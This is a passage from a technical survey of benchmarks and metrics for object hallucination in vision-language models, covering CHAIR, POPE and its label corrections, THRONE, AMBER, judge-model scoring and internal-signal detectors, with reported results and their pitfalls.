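CHAIR also misses any invented object outside its 80 categories. Adding an invented guitar to the bench caption would not change its score. The synonym list maps both "goose" and "duck" to "bird", so a model can call a goose a duck without penalty. The list can also cause correct words to be counted as hallucinations. "Seat" counts as a chair, so a correct mention of a toilet seat may count as a hallucinated chair, and "orange" can count as a fruit when it describes a colour.

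Ben-Kish and colleagues built the OpenCHAIR benchmark to avoid relying on a fixed list of objects. They had a language model write captions in the style of COCO but with more varied objects, then used an image generator to make a picture for each caption. The benchmark has about 5,000 images and some 2,400 types of object. A program extracts the objects named in a model's description of an image, and a language model judges whether an image with the original caption would contain each one. The hallucination rate is the number of "no" answers divided by the number of objects considered. *AdaIAT* (2026) uses a version that leaves out objects the language model is uncertain about.

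The team checked over 400 of each metric's decisions by hand for four captioning models. OpenCHAIR's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to present and hallucinated objects, was 93–95%, compared with 77–90% for CHAIR. OpenCHAIR's main weakness is that it uses a short caption as the record of what an image contains. If the image generator adds a lamp that the caption does not mention, a model that correctly reports the lamp may be marked wrong.

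*ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses real photos. A language model extracts the objects from a caption, and a program pairs them with reference objects from human captions and an object detector so that the pairs are as similar in meaning as possible. An object with no close match is probably a hallucination. ALOHa found 13.6% more hallucinated objects than CHAIR on a set of COCO captions that people had checked, and 30.8% more on nocaps, a dataset with many objects outside the COCO categories.

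### THRONE

Kaul and colleagues designed THRONE for long descriptions, in which matching words often fails to capture the meaning. In one of their examples, a model described a fruit display as attractive to customers, and CHAIR counted the customers as hallucinated people.

THRONE keeps the COCO categories but replaces word matching with questions to language models. A vision-language model first describes each of 5,000 images in detail. Language models then read the description, without the image, and answer for each of the 80 categories whether it implies that such an object is there. Because one language model can misread a description or change its answer when the question is reworded, THRONE uses three models and three wordings of the question. It accepts a verdict only if all nine answers agree and otherwise leaves that object out of the score.

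Ideally, THRONE would conclude that the bench caption implies a cat but no person. But Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, found that it still counts about half of such non-assertive mentions as hallucinations. THRONE is still more accurate than CHAIR overall. Kaul and colleagues manually checked 165 descriptions and estimated that THRONE misjudged 4.3% of objects and CHAIR 8.8%. Many of THRONE's remaining errors came from COCO's definitions, such as a "tv" category that includes computer monitors.

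THRONE also adds recall to the score. It combines precision *P* and recall *R* as

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × *P* × *R* / (0.25 × *P* + *R*),

a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight. The main score uses precision and recall averaged over categories, so that common objects such as people do not dominate. On this measure InstructBLIP scored 76.1 and LRV-Instruction, a model with much shorter descriptions, scored 73.5. LRV-Instruction had slightly higher precision, 78.4% against 77.2%, but much lower recall, 58.8% against 71.9%. CHAIR's logic would have favoured it. Yet if all objects are pooled without averaging by category, LRV-Instruction comes out ahead even on F₀.₅, with 75.3 to 71.5. Adding recall does not remove the need to choose how to weigh errors.

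Most of the false objects in these descriptions were made up rather than misidentified. Kaul and colleagues examined 71 of them by hand and judged that only two were confusions with a similar-looking object.

### AMBER's caption metrics

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was designed to be cheap to run and to cover more than the COCO categories. It has 1,004 images and annotations for 337 kinds of object, including background items such as floors and carpets. Besides yes-or-no questions, it has a generative part that asks a model to "Describe this image." A program then extracts the nouns from the answer and keeps those in the benchmark's object list.

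Let *R* be the set of objects kept from the response, *A* the objects that annotators marked as present, and *H* a set of absent objects that they thought a model might imagine. With |*X*| for the number of objects in a set, the four metrics are:

- CHAIR = 1 − |*R* ∩ *A*| / |*R*|, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the annotations.
- Cover = |*R* ∩ *A*| / |*A*|, the share of annotated objects that the response mentions.
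- Hal = 1 if the response contains any hallucinated object, and 0 otherwise.
- Cog = |*R* ∩ *H*| / |*R*|, the share of mentioned objects that annotators had expected a model to imagine.

AMBER averages each metric over all responses. If the annotators had marked a bench, a bicycle, a wall and a poster in the bench photo and listed a person as a likely hallucination, the two-sentence caption would have a CHAIR of 2/4, a Cover of 2/4, a Hal of 1 and a Cog of 1/4. Cog would count the person, who would be plausible in the scene, but not the cat.

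Cover and Hal together show the trade-off between naming more of an image's objects and avoiding hallucinations. Of the nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, GPT-4V had the lowest CHAIR, 4.6%, and the highest Cover, 67.1%. But 30.7% of its responses contained a hallucination (Hal), compared with 23.6% for Qwen-VL, whose Cover was 49.4%. GPT-4V made fewer errors per object but named more objects. When the team cut responses off at different points, Cover and Hal both rose with length.

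AMBER has some of the same problems as CHAIR in matching words to objects. Its program may count the "water" in "water bottle" as a separate object. The single AMBER Score averages 1 − CHAIR with the F1 on the yes-or-no questions and leaves out Cover, so a model can still improve the caption part of its score by saying less.

### Where current models stand

Many recent CHAIR results are for old models. In November 2026, *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* reported a method that reduced CHAIRᵢ to 10.0% on LLaVA-1.5 and 14.2% on InstructBLIP, both released in 2023. The InstructBLIP figure is more than five times the 2.6% that Li and colleagues had measured without any such method, when the model was writing eight-word captions.

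Hsu and colleagues tested newer open models on COCO images, with captions limited to 128 tokens. They counted only objects that a caption claimed were present, so their figures are not quite CHAIR scores. LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated 28.2% of these objects. The rate was 8.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 7.0% for InternVL3-8B, 6.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 5.7% for LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B.

Results from Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest a smaller improvement in newer models. They used CHAIR's labels to test hallucination detectors and reported the precision-recall score a random detector would get, which equals the share of objects labelled as hallucinated. That share was 25.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 20.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 15.1% for Gemma 4 E4B. The two studies roughly agree about LLaVA-1.5, but they tested different newer models, and Hsu and colleagues used a narrower synonym list that left out broad words such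 as "table" and "seat". It is unclear how much each difference affected the results.

The choice of benchmark can affect the measured hallucination rate as much as the choice of model. The same generation of LLaVA had a CHAIR of only 7.8% in AMBER, where the team had chosen clear images and discarded those that were too hard to annotate. In THRONE, 31.9% of the objects implied by its descriptions were absent from the COCO labels, some of which are incomplete.

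## Yes-or-no questions about objects

Asking a model directly whether an object is in an image avoids two problems with scoring captions: a program has to work out which objects a caption claims are there, and a model can improve its score by writing less. Li and colleagues took this approach in 2023 with POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which became a standard test of object hallucination.

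### How POPE works

POPE uses 500 COCO images, each with several labelled objects, and asks six questions about each image in the form "Is there a … in the image?" The correct answer is "yes" for three of the questions, which name objects in the COCO labels, and "no" for the other three, which name objects that are not. This gives 1,500 questions of each kind.

There are three versions of the test. They share the same "yes" questions and differ in how they choose the absent objects:

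- The random version picks any objects that are missing from the image's labels.
- The popular version picks the missing objects that are most common in the whole image collection.
- The adversarial version picks the missing objects that most often appear together with the objects in the image.

For a photo of an empty bench and a bicycle, a question might be about a toaster in the random version, a chair in the popular version and a person in the adversarial version.

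The adversarial version is the hardest because the absent objects in its questions often appear alongside the objects in the image. Li and colleagues had already found that models tend to hallucinate such objects in captions. When four models described images with a dining table, 56–66% of the objects they hallucinated were among the ten that most often accompany a dining table in COCO. On POPE, InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 88.7% on the random version to 81.4% on the popular one and 74.4% on the adversarial one. Its recall stayed at about 93%, so almost all of the drop came from wrong answers about absent objects. The false-positive rate calculated from these figures rose from about 16% to 45%.

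Researchers now often add images from the A-OKVQA and GQA collections, which brings the total to 27,000 questions, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025).

### Why the share of "yes" answers matters

A model that always says "yes" to balanced questions like these gets 100% recall but only 50% accuracy and precision, for an F1 of 66.7%. MultiModal-GPT, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested, got exactly these scores on the popular and adversarial versions.

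Always answering "yes" on POPE gives an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of about 67%, while tossing a coin gives about 50% on both. F1 is POPE's main score, so the test favours models that lean towards "yes". Li and colleagues therefore also report the share of questions that a model answers with "yes", which should be about 50%. LLaVA answered "yes" 95% of the time on the random version, so its F1 of 68.7% means little. A very low share is also a warning sign, because a model can avoid false positives by answering "no" to everything. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a text on vision-language models, therefore interprets precision together with the share of "yes" answers.

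F1 can also hide large differences between better models. *RePOPE* reports results for 17 models. On the original labels, InternVL2.5-26B ranked first with an average F1 of 90.1%, although it reported 14.4% of the absent objects as present. PaliGemma2-3B reported only 2.7% of them as present, but it ranked 14th with an F1 of 87.4% because it missed more of the objects listed in the labels.

### Errors in the labels

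POPE takes its answer key from COCO's labels, some of which are wrong. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) reported incorrect and ambiguous labels and offered a revised set. For *RePOPE*, Yannic Neuhaus and Matthias Hein rechecked all 500 images. Two people agreed on whether each object was visible, not visible or ambiguous. A teddy bear labelled as a bear, for example, counted as ambiguous because COCO's annotators had not treated such objects consistently.

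Of the "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. Typical mistakes were a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, and a mouse and keyboard labelled as a laptop. The "no" labels were more accurate even though COCO's annotators missed many objects, because each image lacks most of the 80 categories and the missed objects make up a small share of all the possible "no" labels. That share is larger in the popular and adversarial versions, where 2.6% and 2.2% of the "no" labels were wrong, compared with 0.3% in the random version.

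Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and scored the 17 models again. These are the average F1 scores of five of them, with their ranks:

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7% (4th) | 91.1% (12th) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) |
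| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) |

Wrong "yes" labels had raised the scores of models that readily answer "yes". If an image shows only a keyboard and mouse but is labeled as containing a laptop, a model that answers "yes" is marked right and one that answers "no" is marked wrong. InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" to 54.0% of the original questions, and InternVL2.5-78B to 43.7%. On the random version, correcting the labels nearly doubled most models' false positives, so the original labels had hidden about half of these errors.

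The corrections can also turn apparent errors into correct answers. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers a question after a single look at the image when it rates the answer as reliable. Of 234 such answers that POPE marked wrong, the new labels made 137 correct, removed 41 as ambiguous and left 56 as errors.

### Paired questions

On balanced yes-or-no questions, a model that always gives the same answer scores at most 50%, but a model can still get any single question right by luck or from its prior. A paired design asks each question twice, changing the image or the question so that the correct answer changes too, and the model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that always says "yes" then scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores 25% on average.

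*HallusionBench* (2023) built such pairs for vision-language models. It has about 1,129 questions on 346 images, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025). Some questions require the image. Others could be answered from prior knowledge, and the benchmark asks these with and without an image, which may be an edited one. This helps to separate the types of error. A confident wrong answer without any image counts as "language hallucination", although the mistake is about the world rather than a picture. A wrong answer about a supplied image may be a misreading, or "visual illusion". If the answer stays the same after an edit that should change it, the model's prior knowledge is a more likely cause.

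Researchers report three scores for HallusionBench: accuracy over all questions, over question pairs and over figures. *TGIF* (2026) uses accuracy over all questions as its main score, which loses the protection of pairing. At least some open models still score low on the benchmark. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, measured 56% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

It is less clear that the benchmark correctly separates questions that require the image from those that don't. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, ran three models on 951 of the questions with and without the images. How much the image helped on a question did not predict whether the benchmark classed it as requiring the image. They attribute this at least partly to their own method, which works poorly when guessing gets half the answers right.

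Another way to avoid a bias towards "yes" is to drop the yes-or-no format. NOPE (Negative Object Presence Evaluation), one of the benchmarks in the survey by Chen and colleagues, asks open questions whose correct answer is a word such as "nobody" or "nothing". An example for the photo of the empty bench would be "Who is sitting on the bench?"

### DO-Bench: weak perception or pressure from the prompt?

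A model might deny that a visible object is present because it cannot detect the object, or because something in the prompt steers it away from the right answer. In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to separate these causes by varying one at a time within the same scene.

They generated 124 scenes with an image model. Each contains an object that is unusual for the setting, which they placed off-centre among other things. From a copy of the scene they removed an object that people would expect to find there. Five annotators checked all the images. Each scene provides ten yes-or-no items:

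- Four items ask about the unusual object, which is present. The first is neutral, and the others begin with "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain" that the object is not there.
- Four items ask about the missing object, with growing pressure towards a false "yes".
- Two items ask the neutral question about the unusual object again, but show only part of the image. One crop includes the things around the object, and the other shows the object by itself.

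Wang and colleagues call the added sentence a "contextual prior". It differs from a language prior because the false expectation comes from the prompt and need not have been learned in training.

One score, PerceptionAbility, is 100 minus the average percentage of unusual objects that the model denies in the two crops. The other, PriorRobust, summarises errors on the full image as the pressure grows. If *e*₀ to *e*₃ are the error rates at the four levels, the normalised area under their curve is

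*A* = (*e*₀/2 + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃/2) / 3.

PriorRobust is 100 × (1 − the average of the area *A* for the present object and the missing object). Suppose a model denies the present object in 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% of scenes as the pressure grows, and reports the missing one in 0%, 10%, 20% and 30%. *A* is then about 0.32 for the present object and 0.15 for the missing one, so PriorRobust is about 77.

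| Model | Accuracy (%) | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5 | 92.7 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 72.8 | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 47.6 | 89.1 | 36.7 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 28.6 | 89.1 | 8.4 |

These models differ mostly in how they respond to pressure. A model that always gave the same answer, regardless of the image or the pressure, would score 50 on PriorRobust. InstructBLIP scores far below that, so it must mostly have been repeating whatever the prompt claimed.

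PerceptionAbility is harder to interpret because it covers only objects that are present, so a model that always says "yes" would score a perfect 100. InstructBLIP's 89.1 may therefore reflect a tendency to say "yes" as much as an ability to recognize objects. POPE uses balanced questions to expose this tendency.

There is better evidence that the two causes are distinct. Wang and colleagues tested four InternVL2.5 models on every combination of pressure level and view of the unusual object. Denials became more common as pressure increased and less common with closer crops, and each effect held at every level of the other. For most of the models, cropping lowered the error rate by a similar amount at each pressure level. A smaller test with 50 real photos showed the same trends.

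### Are the benchmarks reliable and valid?

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, applied checks from psychological testing to hallucination benchmarks, using 20 versions of nine open models. They correlated the models' scores between two runs with different random seeds, between the original prompts and reworded ones, and between automatic scoring and human ratings. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement.

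| Benchmark | Format | Repeat run | Reworded prompts | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes or no | 0.9996 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER | Yes or no | 0.999 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER | Captions | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | Captions | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal | Open questions | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | Open questions | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

POPE is almost perfectly repeatable and agrees well with people, but its results change greatly with the wording. The yes-or-no tests were reworded by negating each question, which switched the correct answer between "yes" and "no". An unbiased model would still say "yes" about half the time. Otter said "yes" to 76% of the original questions and 80% of the negated ones, and its accuracy fell from 66% to 46%. Qwen-VL-7B leaned towards "no", and its accuracy fell from 79% to 50%. Yan and colleagues blame these biases for the low correlation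 between results on the two versions. Difficulty with negation may also contribute, since even people can find "no" an ambiguous reply to "Is there no car in the image?"

Li and colleagues had judged POPE's stability more favourably. They asked LLaVA the questions in four wordings, none negated, and its F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%. These scores are all close to the 66.7% that a model would get by always saying "yes", so the test mainly showed that LLaVA said "yes" under every wording.

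Yan and colleagues also checked a sample of items by hand and judged 84% of those from POPE to be valid. This is consistent with *RePOPE*, which found 85% of the original labels to be correct and unambiguous. The score did not fully agree with human ratings, partly because it ignores the false explanations that some models added after a correct "yes" or "no".

Open questions did better with rewording but matched human ratings less closely, because the language models grading the answers were inconsistent. Better grading seems possible, since a newer judge model agreed with people 95.5% of the time in an audit of 200 responses for *PVFH-Bench* (2026).

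High repeatability does not guarantee correct answers either. Vo and colleagues asked models their counting questions about altered images five times. The models gave their most frequent answer 93% of the time but were right only 18%.

### Do yes-or-no scores predict errors in descriptions?

A model can write "A man is sitting on the bench" in a description and then answer "no" when asked whether the image contains a person. One difference is that the model wrote the description by continuing a half-finished sentence that called for a person, while the question provides no such sentence. In an example from *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), a model mentioned a dining table and a potted plant when describing a living room, then answered that neither was there.

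Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, measured how often a model denies that an object it has mentioned is in the image. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 images, then asked it whether each object it had mentioned was there. It answered "no" about 10% of the time, and in most of those cases a combination of object detectors didn't find the object either. Yes-or-no tests may therefore understate how much a model invents when it writes freely.

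Li and colleagues had found much closer agreement between models' captions and their answers. InstructBLIP answered "yes" for all 664 tested objects that its captions mentioned, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of 1,034. However, both models tended to answer "yes", which makes agreement with their captions more likely even when the captions are wrong.

A model can also hallucinate an object only when asked about it. Kaul and colleagues show LLaVA-1.5 describing a street scene without mentioning a traffic light, then answering "yes" when asked if there is one, although there is none. Naming an object in the question can lead the model to report it.

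The THRONE paper compared how 11 models ranked on POPE and on THRONE, its own benchmark of free descriptions. The rank correlation was only 0.2. The models included three pairs of an older model and its successor, and the successor generally did better on POPE but slightly worse on THRONE. Eleven models are too few for a precise estimate, and the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. Still, it gives no reason to use a POPE score as a substitute for checking descriptions.

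Kaul and colleagues suspected that POPE's choice of questions was part of the problem, since it covers at most 12 of the 80 categories for each image. They asked about all 80 categories for each of 5,000 images, which raised the correlation with THRONE to 0.4 and cut LLaVA-1.5's precision from 81.9% to 58.7%. They conclude that POPE severely underestimates hallucination.

The full test finds more false objects than POPE, but probably not at a higher rate. LLaVA-1.5's POPE scores imply that it said "yes" to about 20% of the absent objects. If an average image contains four of the 80 categories, a precision of 58.7% in the full test corresponds to a false-positive rate of only about 3%. Precision fell because the full test includes many more absent objects, most of them implausible in the scene, such as a toaster on a park bench.

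### Which tests are saturated?

POPE's random version no longer separates good models well. With corrected labels, the best models of early 2025 had false-positive rates of about 2–3% on it. Neuhaus and Hein consider its "no" questions saturated and note that, across the benchmark, many models answer more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions correctly.

The original labels also limit scores, because about 5.5% of them are plainly wrong. A model that answered every clear question correctly would score at most 94.5%, and less if it disagreed with some of the ambiguous labels. Small differences between models near that limit may only show which one repeats more of COCO's labeling mistakes. In *SpecLook*, the system's answers after a single look were 98.0% correct on the new labels.

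The adversarial version is somewhat less saturated, but Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding DASH-B, which has a similar design but harder questions about absent objects. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) uses the 1,341 DASH-B images that lack the object in question to measure false "yes" answers, and accounts for each model's general answer bias. DO-Bench isn't saturated by the results so far, since the best of the 17 models tested got more than one item in ten wrong.

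## Checking whole answers: judge models and internal signals

A description can name only objects that are in the photo and still be wrong. "Two bicycles are parked beside a bench" would pass a test of object hallucination on the photo of the empty bench, although the photo shows only one bicycle. Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2026), in *ZINA*, sorted the errors in models' descriptions of photos into six types:

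| Type | Example of an error | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Red bicycles become blue | 34.7% | 36.7% |
| Object | A cat becomes a dog | 30.1% | 40.4% |
| Text | The model misreads a sign | 12.3% | 8.6% |
| Number | Four people become three | 10.0% | 6.2% |
| Relation | A cup on the right moves to the left | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Fact | The model names the wrong person or place | 4.6% | 0.8% |

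A check limited to objects would miss about 70% of GPT-4o's errors. To catch those, researchers either use a judge model to check the whole answer or look for signs of error inside the answering model as it generates text.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FaithScore*, proposed a score that needs no reference labels. It takes three steps:

1. ChatGPT splits the answer at its punctuation and separates descriptions of the image from other remarks, such as opinions. Only the descriptions count.
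2. ChatGPT breaks the descriptions into atomic claims, each stating a single fact about an object, a count, a colour, a relation or something else.
3. A vision-language model, called the verifier, checks each claim against the image.

FaithScore is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. Suppose a model describes the bench photo as "Two bicycles are parked beside a bench. It would be a pleasant place to rest." The second sentence is an opinion and drops out. The first gives four claims:

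| Claim | Type | Supported by the photo? |
|---|---|---|
| There is a bench. | Object | Yes |
| There is a bicycle. | Object | Yes |
| There are two bicycles. | Count | No |
| A bicycle is beside the bench. | Relation | Yes |

The score is 3/4, or 0.75. CHAIR would count no errors, because both objects are in the photo. FaithScore also has a sentence-level version, the share of descriptive parts without any false claim. Here it would be 0, because the only descriptive part contains a false claim.

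Models can rank differently under the two versions. LLaVA scored higher than mPLUG-Owl on claims (0.84 to 0.72) but lower on sentence parts (0.70 to 0.73). Like CHAIR, FaithScore ignores omissions, and it tends to fall as answers name more objects. InstructBLIP's score fell from 0.90 for answers with one object to 0.66 for answers with ten. Jing and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting average answer length.

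They also compared FaithScore with human judgments of answers from LLaVA and InstructBLIP. ChatGPT correctly separated descriptions from other remarks 91% of the time, and the best of seven verifiers, LLaVA-1.5, judged 85% of the claims correctly. The final score correlated with human ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.17 for CHAIR. But this comparison favours FaithScore, because the human rating was also based on the share of false claims in each answer, and the annotators started from a list of claims that ChatGPT had drawn up.

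### Grading against a reference answer

An early alternative was to grade the answer as a whole. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open questions of eight kinds. Some ask about colours, counts or positions. Others contain a false premise, such as a question about whether the jam on a slice of bread is strawberry when there is no jam.

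The judge was GPT-4, whose public interface did not yet accept images. It received the question, the model's response, a list of the kinds of objects in the image and a human-written answer. It then rated the response on a scale up to 6. Responses without hallucinations got 3 or more, with higher ratings for more informative ones.

GPT-4's judgments of whether a response contained a hallucination matched people's 94% of the time on responses from two models. GPT-4 flagged 84% of one model's responses and 61% of the other's, so a judge that flagged every response would have matched people's judgments roughly 70% of the time.

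The scale also combines two qualities, so a model can get a higher rating while hallucinating more often. The model with the highest average rating, 2.53, hallucinated in 57% of its responses, while the runner-up, rated 2.43, hallucinated in 55%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive responses can score well. They also selected questions that one version of LLaVA had gotten wrong, so that model's low score is hard to compare with the others.

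### Marking and correcting the wrong words

A developer cannot tell from a single score which words to fix. Wada and colleagues' system, ZINA, marks the wrong words in a description, assigns each error one of the six types and proposes a correction. For the bicycle sentence, it should mark "Two", label it a number error and suggest "One".

In ZINA, one model lists the suspect words and their error types. An ordinary program then marks those words in the text, and a second model reviews each mark in context and writes the correction. Because the program inserts the marks, no model has to copy out the description, where one mistake can spoil everything after it. A single model trained to do the whole job with the same training budget had an F1 of 21.9% for finding errors, compared with 45.2% for ZINA.

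These scores measure agreement with human annotations in the VisionHall dataset. Twelve models wrote its 6,854 descriptions of 4,759 images, and 211 annotators marked the errors. For training, the team also made 20,000 artificial examples by inserting errors into descriptions that annotators had found correct. Some of the inserted errors depend on one another, because a model that invents apples may then describe where they are.

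GPT-4o's F1 was 29.4%, but it had only three examples in its prompt to work from, while ZINA had special training. ZINA's 45.2% is still low, and Wada and colleagues note that it often misses errors. Their main paper does not report how closely the annotators agreed, so the realistic maximum score is unclear. On MHaluBench, where the task is only to decide whether a longer stretch of text contains a hallucination, ZINA's average F1 was 85.8%, against 81.7% for the best earlier system.

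ZINA also needs a detailed human description of each image, which is available in a benchmark but usually not when a user uploads a new photo.

### Questions that change during the test

Fixed questions become less useful as models improve or are trained on them. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, tried to solve this by altering the questions in their benchmark, UniHall. Fuzzing is a way to test software by feeding it many altered inputs until it fails.

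UniHall starts from 2,170 questions in three groups. The object group covers existence, attributes and relations. The instruction group tests whether a model misreads the user's context, accepts a false premise or answers a question that has no answer. The knowledge group covers invented facts, details and sources.

The fuzzing system changes the input in ways that are supposed to leave the correct answer the same. It can add irrelevant text, complicated grammar, a misleading remark that it then denies, or an appeal to an expert. It can also put stickers or writing around the image, add altered copies, or supply several images and tell the model to use only one. A search program tries combinations of these changes on a fifth of the questions and keeps the combinations that produce the most hallucination.

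On the original questions, the hallucination rate was 25.8% for GPT-5.1, 27.7% for GPT-5.2, 32.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 47.3% for the worst model, LLaVA-v1.6-34B. In the fuzzing comparison, the rate rose from 29.8% to 36.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 28.2% to 34.2% for GPT-5.2.

Many of the hallucinations have little to do with misreading images. GPT-5.2 hallucinated on about 600 of the original questions, and about 170 of those were among the 200 questions that have no answer, such as "What is the last digit of pi?", where a wrong reply is a false claim about mathematics. It hallucinated on only 14.5% of the questions about whether an object is present.

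The rise under fuzzing is also hard to interpret. The alterations make the average prompt about 17 times longer, and Zhou and colleagues note that longer prompts often lead to longer answers, which have more room for mistakes. The search also selects inputs that get high hallucination scores from an automatic grader, so it may favour inputs that confuse the grader as well as the model.

### How reliable are the judges?

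Zhou and colleagues scored the same answers with four automatic methods and compared the results with human judgments. The last column is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Method | Accuracy | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge model rates the whole answer from 0 to 10 | 80% | 75% | 0.55 |
| Rules and a judge compare the answer with known right and wrong answers | 74% | 91% | 0.48 |
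| A program splits the answer into claims and checks them | 64% | 90% | 0.34 |
| A judge model splits the answer into claims and checks them | 62% | 83% | 0.29 |

Checking claim by claim, which seems more careful, agreed *less* with people than a single overall rating. The two claim-based methods found most of the answers that people considered hallucinated, but their figures imply a precision of only about 45%, so more than half of the answers they flagged were acceptable to people. One likely reason is that they count a claim as hallucinated if the available evidence does not support it, even if the claim is true. (The paper describes the judge-based version as closer to human judgment than the program-based one, but its own figures show the opposite.)

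Claim-based scores are still useful because they show where an answer went wrong, and Zhou and colleagues argue that these scores are fairer to models such as Gemini that write long answers. But the overall rating is probably better for a developer who wants to know how often people would object to an answer.

A judge may also share the errors of the model it grades. LLaVA-1.5 was the verifier in FaithScore, where it graded six models, including itself, and gave itself the highest score. If it mistakes the dog on the poster for a real dog when describing the bench photo, it may well make the same mistake when verifying the description. The high score may still be accurate, since LLaVA-1.5 was newer than the original LLaVA. Jing and colleagues defend the choice of verifier by noting that it gives short answers, which tend to contain fewer hallucinations. They measured its accuracy only on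 answers from other models, so it is unknown how much, if at all, grading itself raised its score.

A judge may also rely on the text it receives and barely use the image. Wada and colleagues tested GPT-4o on VisionHall with and without the images. Its F1 for finding errors was 29.4% with them and 27.0% without, so nearly all of its success must have come from comparing the model's description with the human one. This shows that giving a judge the image does not guarantee that the image affects the verdict, though it does not show which source GPT-4o would follow if the image and the human description conflicted.

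A verifier without a human description has to use the image, but it still reads the claim first. On POPE, some models tend to say "yes" when a question names an object. A verifier with the same tendency would approve false claims and make the answering model look more accurate than it is.

### Signals inside the answering model

A judge model takes extra time and computing power. Some detectors avoid this by using numbers the answering model already produces while generating its answer. Chen, Yang and colleagues, whose study supplied some of the CHAIR results above, compared seven such detectors. Each detector scores how likely each object word is to be a hallucination.

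The simplest internal signals use the model's probabilities for the next token. Negative log likelihood is higher when the model gives a word a lower probability. If "man" has a probability of 0.1, its negative log likelihood is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. At 0.9, it is about 0.1. A high value may be a warning sign. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over all possible next tokens. Neither can catch a confident mistake, such as describing a "man" on a bench who isn't in the image because the language prior made the word almost certain.

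Other detectors use attention, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the current one. One detector adds up the attention from an object word to the visual tokens, on the theory that this sum is lower when the object is hallucinated. Another adds up the attention to the words already written, which should be high if the model is relying on its own text.

A third group of detectors uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. They test whether the hidden state of the word "man" resembles that of any image patch, or whether the patches alone would lead the model to predict "man". A probe is a small classifier trained on internal signals from labelled examples.

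Chen and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated object a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 50%. They also included a baseline that uses only a word's position in the caption and rates later words as more likely to be hallucinated.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Average of six models |
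|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 72.2% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 70.3% |
| Entropy | 73.6% | 68.5% | 67.3% | 71.9% |
| Prediction from image patches | 74.8% | 69.1% | 69.8% | 76.2% |
| Similarity to image patches and the prompt | 82.8% | 64.7% | 80.2% | 79.5% |
| Attention to the image | 81.4% | 79.3% | 76.2% | 81.3% |
| Attention to earlier words | 83.4% | 77.1% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Position alone | 83.2% | 73.9% | 72.2% | 79.7% |

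Using position alone works nearly as well on average as the best detectors, though it ignores both the image and the meaning of the caption. The gap is larger on the newer Qwen and Gemma models, where the best detector beats it by 5 and 8 points.

### Why later words confuse the detectors

Later words are more often wrong, and models also pay less attention to the image as a caption goes on. Low attention can therefore go with hallucination even if it has no direct connection to it. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, found this pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 5,000 COCO images. These invented figures show how it works:

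| Average attention to the image | Early words | Late words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct objects (80% early) | 30 | 10 | 26 |
| Hallucinated objects (20% early) | 32 | 12 | 16 |

Hallucinated objects get slightly more attention than correct ones at each position, but less overall, because most of them come late, where attention is lower. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. In the real captions, hallucinated words received at least as much attention as correct words at most positions.

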